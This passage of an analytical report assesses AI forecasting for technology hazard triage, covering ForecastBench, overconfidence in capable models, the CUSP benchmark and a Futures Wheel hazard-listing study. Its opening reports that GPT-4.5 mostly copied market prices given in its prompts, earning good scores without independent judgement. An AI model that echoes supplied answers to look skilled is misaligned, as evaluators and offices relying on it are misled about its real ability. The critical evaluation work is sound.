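Good Judgment's most serious objection concerns the market prices that ForecastBench gives its entrants. Bastani and colleagues had disclosed in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. Prediction markets are accurate, so copying them earns a good score but reveals little about a model's own judgement. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement did not mention the problem and that nobody had examined whether the leading systems forecast independently.

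In support, Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on decisions by the US Federal Reserve, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment adds that before the September 2025 meeting its superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI had at one point been below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but one question is weak evidence. Moving from 93% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.005.

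The institute does not appear to have answered Good Judgment directly, but it did answer questions from Dominus, who recalculated the scores from the institute's public data. The institute explained that entrants on the main leaderboard can use tools, so the market price on the day forecasts are due is an appropriate standard for them. The difficulty adjustment uses that standard. In August 2026, an entrant that submitted the price from its prompt unchanged would have scored about 70.9 on the index, and one that managed to submit the fresher price from the due date would have scored 72.3. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so it was not simply copying either price. It may have started from a price and adjusted it, but the superforecasters could do that too, since they also saw the prices and mention them in some of their written explanations.

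Most other entrants added nothing to the market. Dominus found that 442 of 527 were significantly less accurate than the due-date price, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. This is a harsh standard, since no entrant saw that price, but three quarters of leaderboard entries also scored no higher than they would have by submitting the older price they were given. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, reached a similar conclusion about frontier models across 25 rounds. It found that superforecasters added far more in their single round.

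Nobody runs a market on whether a particular new solvent or gene-editing method will cause serious harm within 15 years, so the relevant scores for triage are those that models achieve without seeing a market price. ForecastBench ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% to every question. These models had basic prompts and no access to news, so a 2026 system that does its own research would probably do much better. Even so, the difference suggests that much of a respectable score can come from the market price.

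Copying the crowd's forecasts would also reproduce its mistakes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on a study of about a million resolved questions, which found that crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

FutureEval measures independent skill better because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts, though bots that search the web may still find prediction-market prices for similar events. A cleaner test for triage would use questions with no published crowd forecast and block access to any that appeared later.

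### Overconfidence and average scores

A good average score can conceal overconfidence. Suppose one system gives a probability of 80% to each of 100 events, and 80 of them happen. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.16. A second system gives 100% to each of 100 events, and 84 happen. Its Brier score is also 0.16, but 16 events it rated as certain did not happen. The second system would be more dangerous to rely on, because an office has no reason to look again at a technology rated as certainly harmless.

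In *Is Capability a Liability?*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper released in May, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a situation in which models are badly overconfident and the more capable ones do worse. The paper covers 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All 29 have since been superseded.

Merrill and colleagues asked each model to forecast a value by giving five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, instead of answering a yes/no question. If a model's forecasts are calibrated, the outcome should exceed its 90th percentile only one time in ten. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to asking a yes/no question at every possible threshold and adding up the Brier scores. They also calculated the rank correlation between the models' general capability, measured by an index of standard benchmarks, and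 their forecasting accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

The problem first appeared in forecasts about a computer strategy game similar to *Civilization*, in which AI players build empires. More capable models were better at predicting the near future (correlation +0.67) but worse at the longest horizon (−0.42). The reversal occurred only for quantities that could collapse, such as a country's treasury or population. More capable models remained somewhat better at predicting the number of technologies a country had, which can never fall.

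To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics. In each one, infections grew exponentially until a public-health intervention turned them around. The models saw 60 steps of the rising phase as unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. More capable models did worse. In a second set of series, the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar crash, and here the more capable models did better. A crash alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, which appeared only when accelerating growth came first. The same pattern turned up in historical data:

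| Series | Data | Correlation of capability with accuracy | Effect of telling models the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | 50 series | −0.62 | Weakened the pattern |
| Straight-line growth, then a crash | Simulated series | +0.61 | Not applicable |
| COVID-19 cases | 60 countries | −0.54 | Reversed it |
| House prices from the end of 2005 | 19 US cities | −0.67 | Removed it |
| Hyperinflation | 12 episodes | −0.59 | No effect |
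| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 seasons in US states and territories, 1928–1962 | −0.41 | Mostly removed it |
| Influenza | 50 recent US series | +0.14 | Not applicable |

Influenza served as a check on whether the problem affected disease data generally. The problem did not appear with influenza, apparently because even explosive influenza seasons rise and fall less steeply than severe measles outbreaks.

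### How a better model makes a worse forecast

To illustrate the mechanism, suppose an outbreak has been doubling every week and has reached 1,000 cases a week. Two models forecast weekly cases six weeks ahead. The weaker model barely accounts for the doubling. It gives a 60% chance of more than 1,000 cases and puts its 90th percentile at 4,000. The stronger model accounts for the doubling but also for the fact that outbreaks end. It gives a 50% chance of more than 1,000 cases and puts its 90th percentile at 64,000, the result of six more doublings. The outbreak peaks early and falls to 500 cases by the sixth week.

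The stronger model does better on the yes/no question of whether there will be more than 1,000 cases, with a Brier score of 0.25 against the weaker model's 0.36 (lower is better). It does much worse on the 90th percentile. When the outcome falls below a forecaster's 90th percentile, the standard penalty is a tenth of the difference. With an outcome of 500 cases, the weaker model's 90th percentile of 4,000 gives a penalty of 0.1 × (4,000 − 500) = 350, and the stronger model's 64,000 gives 0.1 × (64,000 − 500) = 6,350.

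The errors in Merrill and colleagues' data were also concentrated at the upper end. More capable models raised their 90th percentile to follow the growth but left their 10th percentile about where it was. Yes/no scoring hid this. In the strategy game, more capable models did better on yes/no questions (+0.45) but worse on quantities in the same worlds. Merrill and colleagues also took the forecasts for quantities that could collapse and converted them into yes/no forecasts. The more capable models again did better, with a correlation of +0.50. Because the forecasts were identical, the reversal came from the scoring rule.

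However, a high 90th percentile is not always a mistake. When the outcome exceeds the percentile, the penalty is nine tenths of the difference. If the invented outbreak had kept doubling, the weaker model's penalty would have been 54,000 and the stronger model's zero. The stronger model's forecast has the lower average penalty if the chance of continued doubling is above 10%.

The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of test cases. Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the growth in them had ended, so even a forecaster who gave continued growth the correct probability would look too alarmist. They accept that these cases can't show how often models fail in practice. The measles result is more convincing because it covers every usable season in 35 years, whether severe or mild. It is also less alarming, because the correlation shrank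 from −0.50 to −0.08 among the models that could be compared once they were told that the numbers described a communicable disease, and a model doing triage would always be told what it was assessing.

Knowing the subject did not always improve the models' forecasts. When asked directly, models identified the hyperinflation crises in 46 of 48 attempts, but naming the subject did not make their forecasts better. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave a median roughly seven million times too high.

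More reasoning may not fix this either. Merrill and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum in most of the tests, but in the strategy game the pattern was stronger among models that reasoned at length. A comparison of Meta's Llama 3.1 models suggests that training contributes. Greater size and the additional training that turns a raw model into an assistant both made long-range forecasts worse when growth collapsed. Newer models may behave differently, although the more capable models in the study tended to do worse.

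In triage, this error would give too high a priority to the technologies growing fastest. The expected loss L in the priority formula depends heavily on the worst outcomes, so a model whose upper estimates are 16 times too high could overstate L several times over. Even an office willing to accept some exaggeration for the sake of caution would have only 20 reviews to allocate. It would use too many on technologies that are being adopted quickly and too few on those that, like asbestos, do their damage slowly.

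Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring whole distributions, or at least asking yes/no questions at extreme thresholds. The institute planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. FutureEval already includes numerical questions, and in spring 2026 the bots did best on these, outscoring the professionals by 3.47 points, though on only 21 questions. So models are not bad at forecasting quantities in general, and their weakness may be limited to rapid growth that can suddenly end.

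### From tournament questions to hazards

Tournament questions and hazard triage both require estimating the probability of an event from incomplete evidence, often with no close precedent. The 2026 results are good evidence that the best AI systems can do this about as well as skilled people when the question is precise and the answer arrives soon. An office that needs to know whether a factory will open by June or a regulator will approve a product this year could reasonably give such a system's forecast as much weight as a professional's.

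The scores are a much weaker test of accuracy on very small probabilities, such as the 1% and 0.1% that determined the order of the two technologies in the earlier example. A system could top the leaderboard even if its probability for every rare disaster were wrong by a factor of ten. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% worsens their expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is nearly 60 times as large, and even that lead could be due to chance.

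Tournaments also favour questions that resolve soon. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months, and a third of the market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024 had not resolved two years later. Good results on short-range forecasts may not hold for longer ones, and the harms that concern a safety office can take decades to appear. In the measles data, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.64 at two weeks and −0.41 at twenty weeks.

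Triage also needs conditional forecasts. In the priority formula, p is the chance of harm if nobody scrutinises the technology early, but most tournament questions are unconditional. According to Alexander, who spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute tested conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them. Estimating a, the share of the loss that scrutiny would avert, is harder still, because nobody can observe the same technology both with and without scrutiny. The institute is using the strategy game to study such questions, since a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

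Forecasters may also be poor at predicting technology itself. Alexander reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and in November it did. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so a single surprise would mean little. But the biosecurity experts and superforecasters described earlier also underestimated AI progress, predicting that AI would match virologists years later than it did.

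Finally, someone has to write each question before a system can answer it. ForecastBench takes its questions from existing data series and platforms, so people have already decided that the subject is worth measuring or betting on. A hazard that nobody has thought of has no data series or market. A forecasting tournament in 1906 would have tested foresight about asbestos only if someone had thought to ask about the dust.

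## Predicting which scientific advances will happen

An office can examine a technology before it arrives only if someone expects it. Forecasting tournaments seldom include questions about laboratory results, so *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a test made up almost entirely of such questions. Models did well at recognising how an advance would come about, but no better than chance at predicting whether it would. This difference matters for triage, although some of it comes from how the questions were written.

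### Four questions about each advance

CUSP covers 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026 in eight disciplines. Those in the natural sciences are papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and those in AI come from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards. GPT-4o turned the abstracts into questions, and Grok-3, a model from a different company, removed the faulty ones, which left 17,429 of four kinds:

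- whether the advance will happen by a given month;
- which of four technical approaches will make it possible;
- how the model itself would solve the problem, in free text;
- in which month the result will become public.

Six models answered the questions. The newest was GPT-5.4, which has a knowledge cutoff of August 2025 and is now several versions old. On events after its cutoff, it picked the right mechanism 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was right about whether an advance would happen only 49.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it was overconfident on these yes/no questions, with an average stated confidence of about 70%. None of the other five models was right more than 53% of the time. GPT-5.4's predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average.

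Another model scored the free-text answers out of 10. GPT-5.4's proposals scored 6.2 for technical detail but 3.3 for similarity to the method that worked. The much older GPT-4o scored 2.9 and 2.2, so the newer model improved far more in technical detail than in predicting the right method. These scores are rough, since they correlated at only 0.34 with human markers' scores on a sample of 60 answers.

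### The opioid example

One event concerns the mu opioid receptor, the protein through which morphine and fentanyl relieve pain. When a drug activates the receptor, a partner protein swaps one small molecule, GDP, for another, GTP, and this swap can run in either direction. In December 2025, researchers reported two compounds that favour the release of GTP over its binding. In mice, barely effective doses of such a compound made the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl stronger and longer-lasting, without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart.

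GPT-5.4 answered no when asked whether anyone would show this by December 2025, on the grounds that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. It answered yes to an altered version in which the compounds had the same preference but did not enhance pain relief. When asked about the mechanism, it chose compounds that activate the receptor only weakly. It predicted that the result would appear in November 2029, nearly four years too late. Its free-text answer described an elaborate research programme that combined biosensor measurements, a statistical model of the receptor and automated drug design.

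CUSP marks the yes/no and mechanism answers wrong, but none is unreasonable. Most narrow findings don't appear by any given month. The altered claim leaves out breathing and the heart, so it could come true in more ways than the real one. CUSP counts it as false because the abstract reports the opposite, but another compound in another laboratory might have fitted it.

### What the yes/no score measures

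CUSP draws only on advances that happened, so its questions with the answer "no" come from altered claims rather than failed research. Grok-3 accepted an alteration if the abstract no longer directly supported the claim, but such a claim can still be true. For example, a 2024 abstract reported that interactions between metal atoms outweigh the effect of the oxide support in certain catalysts. The altered question adds "for particle sizes below 2 nm" and is marked "no", although the abstract does not mention that size. Other altered questions require an implausibly precise forecast. A shielding film had blocked about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference at a thickness of one micrometre, and the altered question changes the figure to 75.

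Telling real claims from altered ones is much harder than judging whether a field will make progress, and GPT-5.4 could barely do it. Across all events, it answered yes to 63.5% of the real claims and 60.3% of the altered ones. It did no better on events from before its cutoff, though many of them were probably in its training data. This suggests that the questions didn't mainly test foresight, because knowing the outcome should have helped if they did.

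Wu and colleagues also gave models web search on a sample of 500 events. One version returned only material from before the model's cutoff, and the other was unrestricted. The date score in the table is 1 for the exact month and falls by about a tenth for each month of error.

| GPT-5.4's task | Events | No search | Search up to the cutoff | Unrestricted search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | Before cutoff | 49% | 62% | 61% |
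| Will it happen? | After cutoff | 53% | 49% | 55% |
| By what mechanism? | Before cutoff | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| By what mechanism? | After cutoff | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| When? (date score) | Before cutoff | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| When? (date score) | After cutoff | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.75 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that older literature consistently improves forecasts, but for GPT-5.4 nearly all the improvement came on events before the cutoff, where the permitted material probably included the papers that reported the results. On the 123 later events, older literature helped a little with dates, while scores on the yes/no and mechanism questions fell slightly, which could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed much the same pattern, but DeepSeek R1 gained seven percentage points on the mechanism questions.

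The test with unrestricted search is more informative, because GPT-5.4 could look up each result and still answered only 55% of the yes/no questions on later events correctly. In the catalyst example, it found the right paper but overlooked the condition about particle size. The best of the four models with unrestricted search reached 78% over the whole sample, so the questions are meaningful, but they test careful reading of detailed conditions as well as foresight. GPT-5.4's near-chance score is therefore only weak evidence that models can't judge whether an advance is coming.

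People did better than GPT-4o in a small comparison on 100 AI events, with both given the same search results. They answered 73% of the yes/no questions correctly, against GPT-4o's 52.5%, and 67% of the mechanism questions, against 40%. However, they answered after many of the events had happened. They had to skip any events they recognised, but a half-remembered headline could still have helped them, just as leaked knowledge helps a model. GPT-4o is also a poor stand-in for current models. GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism for 82% of the AI events in the full set, although most of those events came before its cutoff.

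### Why the dates look late

Wu and colleagues treat the late predicted dates as a bias that could delay investment in fast-moving fields. Much of the lateness may come from the choice of events. CUSP's collection ends in March 2026, about seven months after GPT-5.4's cutoff, so it leaves out any advance that took longer than that to happen.

Suppose that 100 possible advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time over the next 28 months. A well-calibrated forecaster predicts the midpoint, 14 months away, for each one. A collection that includes only advances from the first seven months contains the 25 earliest, which arrived after 3.5 months on average, so the predicted dates look 10.5 months too late. For the other 75, the predicted dates are 3.5 months too early on average, and over all 100 the errors cancel out. The 28-month period is invented, so the example doesn't show that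 GPT-5.4 is unbiased, but it does show that an average error of 9.5 months on events chosen this way isn't enough to establish bias.

The date scores have a related problem. Always guessing the average date of the later events easily beat every model, but nobody could have done this at the time because it requires knowing when the events happened. Llama 3.3 had the best date score of the models, although it was the worst at picking mechanisms. Its guesses clustered around mid-2025, near the middle of its test period.

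CUSP also has a few questions written before anyone knew the answer, which avoids the problem. In one, models had to predict when an AI system would reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, given a record of 79.6% in April 2026. A system reached 83% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted. This is only one question, but the result fits the underestimates of AI progress described earlier.

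### Newer models and real failures

Models look more capable in tests that include real failures. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the code of a machine-learning system, its current score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. Opus 5.5 was the most accurate over 269 changes. It got the direction of the change in score right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variance in the results. Bansal and colleagues estimate that running only its top-ranked idea would achieve, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea. The test was fairly generous, since the models were given the exact code and half of the ideas were attempts to lower the score, some of which may have been recognisable.

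Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When the true change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. This is expected of any forecaster with partial knowledge, because the largest results are partly due to things nobody could foresee. If a calibrated forecaster accounts for 49% of the variance, its predictions rise by only 0.49 on average for each unit of actual change. Opus 5.5's rose by 0.61, so if anything they were too extreme. An office therefore cannot use a modest forecast to rule out a large effect.

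In biology, models were good at ranking hypotheses but bad at giving them probabilities. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested models on hypotheses such as "this drug raises the activity of this gene in this type of cancer cell", and supplied results from related experiments. Claude Opus 5 gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 74% of the time. Yet neither had a significantly better Brier score than a forecaster who always says 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. The test was designed so that half the hypotheses were true. Fewer are true in ordinary research, so low probabilities might be more appropriate there.

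Training helped. A much smaller open model that Igoe and colleagues trained on 96,000 such cases ranked hypotheses correctly 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177. But when they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it stayed calibrated but lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. Training also helps models choose between AI research ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports that a specially trained GPT-4.1 with access to a paper search picked the better of two ideas about language processing 64.4% of the time, far more often than human experts did. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small trained models matched or beat frontier models at a similar task. A safety office would struggle to copy this approach, because it has few examples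 of technologies that proved harmful and they come from very different fields.

Experts were better than AI models at judging which of their own predictions to trust in Sehwag, Lau and colleagues' *SciPredict* (2026), a test on 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted between 14% and 26% of the results correctly, and the experts about 20%. The experts and models also rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on results they considered least predictable and about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. An office could have relied on the experts' predictions for results they considered predictable, but it could not have used the models' ratings to choose among their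 answers. All these models are out of date, and someone should repeat the comparison with current ones.

Results from economics are more encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) had models predict the effects of interventions from plans that researchers had registered in advance. It describes the forecasts as "generally very accurate", and the models gave wider ranges for effects that were harder to predict. Both findings conflict with SciPredict's. The subject may explain part of the difference, since many economic interventions have modest effects and a forecaster can do fairly well by always predicting a modest effect.

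### Recognising a change and predicting it

CUSP compares two different kinds of question, so its mechanism questions may be easier. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *RAP*, ask about the same change before and after it happens. They divide AI research into fields and each field into directions, and ask whether a direction's share of papers will rise or fall over the next six months. They later ask which happened. The organisers picked the directions without looking at the outcomes, which avoids the selection problem in CUSP's dates.

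Without a search tool, GPT-6-sol was right about 53% of the time on forecasts and 52% of the time on changes that had already happened. Searching the literature raised its accuracy on past changes to about 73%. On forecasts, the stronger models gained little from searching, and some did worse. Small six-month shifts may be close to random, in which case nobody could forecast them well.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found a similar gap in a study of language model training. The strongest models matched completed training curves to the settings that produced them 82–86% of the time. But when the matching relied on the models' own forecasts of the curves, accuracy was near chance.

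A forecast as broad as "new uses of gene editing" will nearly always be right, but it gives a safety office no specific technology to examine. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for five research ideas and checked whether papers in the following months matched any of them. With one prompting method, the small Qwen2.5-7B had at least one match in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for the stronger GPT-4.1. Qwen's ideas were also broader, which makes a match more likely, but the study could not determine how much of the difference this explained.

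### Which research becomes influential

Triage may not require exact forecasts if a model can pick out the small share of research that leads to new technology. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (Tao, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015, measuring impact by the number of patents that cited each paper. Papers to which GPT-5-mini gave a high score for impact over ten years were 10.6 times as likely as a random paper to be in the top band for patent citations, but only 56% of the papers in that band got a high score. A broader score, based on features such as how easily the method could be used, identified 89% of them but also flagged many more papers that had little impact. An office whose priority is to avoid missing important research would prefer the broader score.

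Neither score was precise for individual papers, and accuracy varied greatly by field. The papers are also old enough that the models' training data may have included their outcomes, and the prompts included the authors' names and funders. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not show that the models can forecast.

Models may recognise even fairly recent work, which is a serious problem when testing their predictions. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, on 675 late-stage cancer trials. Trials are otherwise good test material because some stop early. But given only a trial's design, the models could produce its exact registration number for 43–69% of the trials. The input can also leak the answer, because the recorded enrolment of a stopped trial counts only the patients who joined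 before it stopped.

There is less evidence on how well models predict whether people will adopt a technology. Most evaluations compare models' ratings of products with people's ratings. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026) cites one in which the best model's ratings correlated at 0.43 with average human judgement, while two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60 with each other. Matching people's opinions of a product is weak evidence that a model can predict whether they will own it, so the paper instead compares ratings by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with reported ownership.

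### From plausible routes to priorities

CUSP's mechanism questions take it for granted that someone will achieve the result, and they include the right approach among the options. A score of 79% on them says little about how likely any route is to succeed. The probability that a particular route leads to a dangerous capability is

P(route) = q × r

where q is the chance that anyone achieves the capability in the period and r is the chance that, if so, they do it by this route. Suppose a model is right to put r at 0.79 but can't tell whether q is 5% or 50%. The route's probability could then be anywhere from 4% to 40%. The probability of harm p in the priority formula varies in proportion, and a tenfold error in p was enough to reverse the order of the two technologies in the earlier example. In practice r is uncertain too, because nobody gives an office four options that include the right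 one.

Models are therefore more useful for listing the routes to a harmful capability than for deciding which routes to ignore. Searching helped models recognise recent changes much more than it helped them predict future ones, so an office would probably gain more from having a model check the literature for progress on each route every few months than from asking it once to predict a date. A distant predicted date is a particularly poor reason to drop a technology from scrutiny. An office that trusted GPT-5.4's forecast, for example, would not have expected a compound that strengthens fentanyl until late 2029.

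## Comparing hazard lists written by models and by people

Models should be good at finding candidate hazards, the first of the three tasks in triage, because they draw on a vast amount of text and can write a list in seconds. Few studies compare their lists with people's, and most of those concern AI products. In these studies, models listed more hazards than people did, but many of the hazards would apply to almost any technology, and specialists could still name important ones that the models had missed.

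### A Futures Wheel with simulated participants

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough comparison, which uses the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from the early 1970s. Participants write a new development in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next if it occurred. Their answers are the first-order consequences. They ask the same question about each answer to get the second-order consequences, then repeat the step for the third-order ones. For example, if the development is a "griefbot", a chatbot that imitates a dead relative, families might begin to include avatars of the dead in everyday conversation. This could lead them to quarrel and sue each other over misuse of the avatars, and the lawsuits could overload the courts.

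The study used six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, as participants. The researchers gave each copy a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. They wanted a more balanced range of answers, because more than 90% of the third-round answers in a pilot without these attitudes were risks. The copies worked separately through three rounds and sorted their own third-order consequences into risks and benefits. Another model then removed duplicates. A run took about two minutes and cost less than ten cents.

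Fröhling and colleagues did 30 runs for each of four products. From most to least mature, these were a chatbot companion for lonely people, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a griefbot, and a hypothetical "death app" that matches people seeking to end their lives with providers. Depending on the product, an average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, which amounted to 27 to 47 distinct risks. Six human experts per product, working alone with the same method, produced 7 to 17. Other experts, who could ask an AI model for suggestions, produced 23 to 32.

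### How distinct the risks are

The model's totals are inflated because the instructions for removing duplicates covered only items with "exactly the same meaning". In one run, removing these reduced the list from 27 risks to 25. The published list of 31 griefbot risks has separate entries for overwhelming demand on mental health systems, increased demand for new therapies, rising costs of mental health care, the expansion of specialised services, and systems overburdened by people dependent on AI. A safety office would probably treat these as one or two hazards.

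Near-duplicates would also distort the priority formula, which adds up p × L × a over a technology's separate hazards. If five entries describe one hazard, the sum counts that hazard five times, and the technology can move up the ranking because its list is repetitive. Someone would have to merge the duplicates before using any total.

The lists also resemble each other. All four include overloaded health services and a loss of trust in some institution or technology. These would be serious harms, but an office can't use a hazard that appears on every list to choose between technologies. The lists are similar partly because the third-round prompt specifies "systemic" consequences, meaning those with a significant effect on international markets, or on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, that can spread widely. Almost any product can be linked to hospitals, courts and markets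 by a long enough chain of consequences.

A reviewer would often learn more from the earlier rounds, which are closer to the mechanism of harm. A reviewer of asbestos in 1898 would have needed to know that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A warning about rising demand for health care would also have been true, but it would not have helped anyone decide what to inspect.

The number of different risks the model produced levelled off after about 20 runs, and the mix of topics hardly changed from one run to the next. None of the model's final risks was environmental, and trials with GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 produced almost no environmental consequences. The human participants did not think of any environmental risks either, so this gap is not unique to models.

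### What the raters compared

A group of 170 experts, recruited online, rated the model's risks, and another 120 rated the risks people had suggested. The raters did not know where the risks came from. The table compares the model with people who had no AI help, who appear to include both laypeople and experts. Fröhling and colleagues give these detailed results for three of the products. Every row except the first uses a scale from 1 to 5.

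| Rating (model / unaided people) | AI toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings that called the risk systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| The risk is present only in this product | 3.02 / 3.54 | 2.82 / 2.91 | 2.87 / 3.54 |
| I have not heard of the risk before | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
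| The risk is useful for policy | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |

According to the paper's abstract, experts' risks were fewer and less systemic than the model's but "judged more likely". The detailed results do not show this higher likelihood for unaided people as a whole. Their risks were rated about as likely as the model's for the toy and the death app, and clearly less likely for the griefbot. Small differences mean little, because different people rated the two sets and may have used the scale differently.

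The model did best on the share of systemic risks, but this is the least informative result. The prompt asked for systemic consequences and defined them, and the experts' rating card gave essentially the same definition. The researchers also excluded raters who did not agree that a sample risk was systemic. A high score therefore mainly shows that the model followed its instructions. An office looking for hazards would care more about specificity, on which people did better for the toy and the death app. It would also care about novelty, but neither the model's risks nor people's surprised the raters much.

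### What specialists rejected and added

Seven specialists, called "domain leaders" in the study, reviewed the risks more closely in interviews. They worked in fields such as child–computer interaction, death studies and palliative care, and four were doctoral students. They judged about 75% of the model's risks to be systemic, compared with 93% for the larger group of experts. Individual specialists differed considerably, with one accepting 58% of the death app's risks and another 92%.

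They gave five main reasons for rejecting risks:

- The risk was too generic. Data breaches, for example, can happen with any AI product.
- The product would not plausibly cause it. One specialist doubted that griefbots could bring about "a collapse of social cohesion".
- The wording was too vague, as in "changes in family values".
- The harm affected individuals or families and was not systemic.
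- The consequence seemed good, such as the expansion of international health services.

Four of these would also be good reasons in triage, but the objection about individual harm would not, because a technology can do great damage by harming people one at a time, as asbestos did.

The specialists also added 19 risks they thought the lists lacked: six for the toy, six for the griefbot and seven for the death app. A child might tell only the toy about abuse, so that no school or police officer hears of it. Children might grieve when a manufacturer discontinues a toy they have grown attached to, and discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Someone could use the sensitive data in a griefbot for blackmail. The death app could feed a grey market in pharmaceuticals, or steer women towards assisted dying where they have little access to health care.

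The abuse example is more useful to a safety office than most of the model's entries. It identifies who would be harmed and which safeguard would fail, and it suggests something to test before the toy goes on sale. Writing it required knowing that child protection relies on adults noticing what children say and passing it on. This fact was probably in the model's training data, but the model's list did not connect it with the toy.

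Some of the other additions are weaker. One was that griefbots are so flexible that nobody can foresee their effects, which gives a reviewer nothing to examine. Others were more concrete versions of risks already on the list, such as coercion of vulnerable people and illegal activity around the death app. The specialists had also read the list before adding to it, and several said it spared them from starting with a blank page, so it is unknown what they would have written without it. The figure of 19 also doesn't include everything the model missed, since another seven specialists would have thought of other things.

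An office could make a rough estimate of what is missing if a model and a panel wrote their lists independently. If the model finds m hazards, the panel finds n, and k appear on both lists, the estimated total is

m × n / k

The calculation ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many hazards a model and a human panel both missed. Suppose the model finds 40 hazards and the panel finds 20, with 10 in common. The panel found a quarter of the model's hazards, so its 20 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be about 80. The two lists together contain 50 different hazards, leaving about 30 that neither found. The estimate will be too low if the model and the panel notice the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones, which is likely when both rely on the same literature.

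### Ratings that hardly separate the products

Technologies can be ranked by their ratings only if those ratings differ. In the study's summary figures, which differ slightly from the averages in the table, mean likelihood ranged only from 3.57 for the griefbot to 3.84 for the soft toy. Mean severity ranged from 3.51 for the chatbot companion to 3.70 for both the soft toy and the death app.

Many offices that use such scales multiply likelihood by severity. Doing so here gives the toy the highest score, 14.2, and no product could score below 12.5, only 12% less. By contrast, in the earlier example of two technologies, reviewing one was worth more than six times as much as reviewing the other. The four products may be about equally dangerous, but nobody can check, because the study has no outcomes to compare with the ratings.

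The study's rating method would hide differences between the lists. On a five-point scale, a 1% chance and a 0.1% chance are both rated "very unlikely". Averaging over a long list also hides the worst item, which may account for most of the expected loss.

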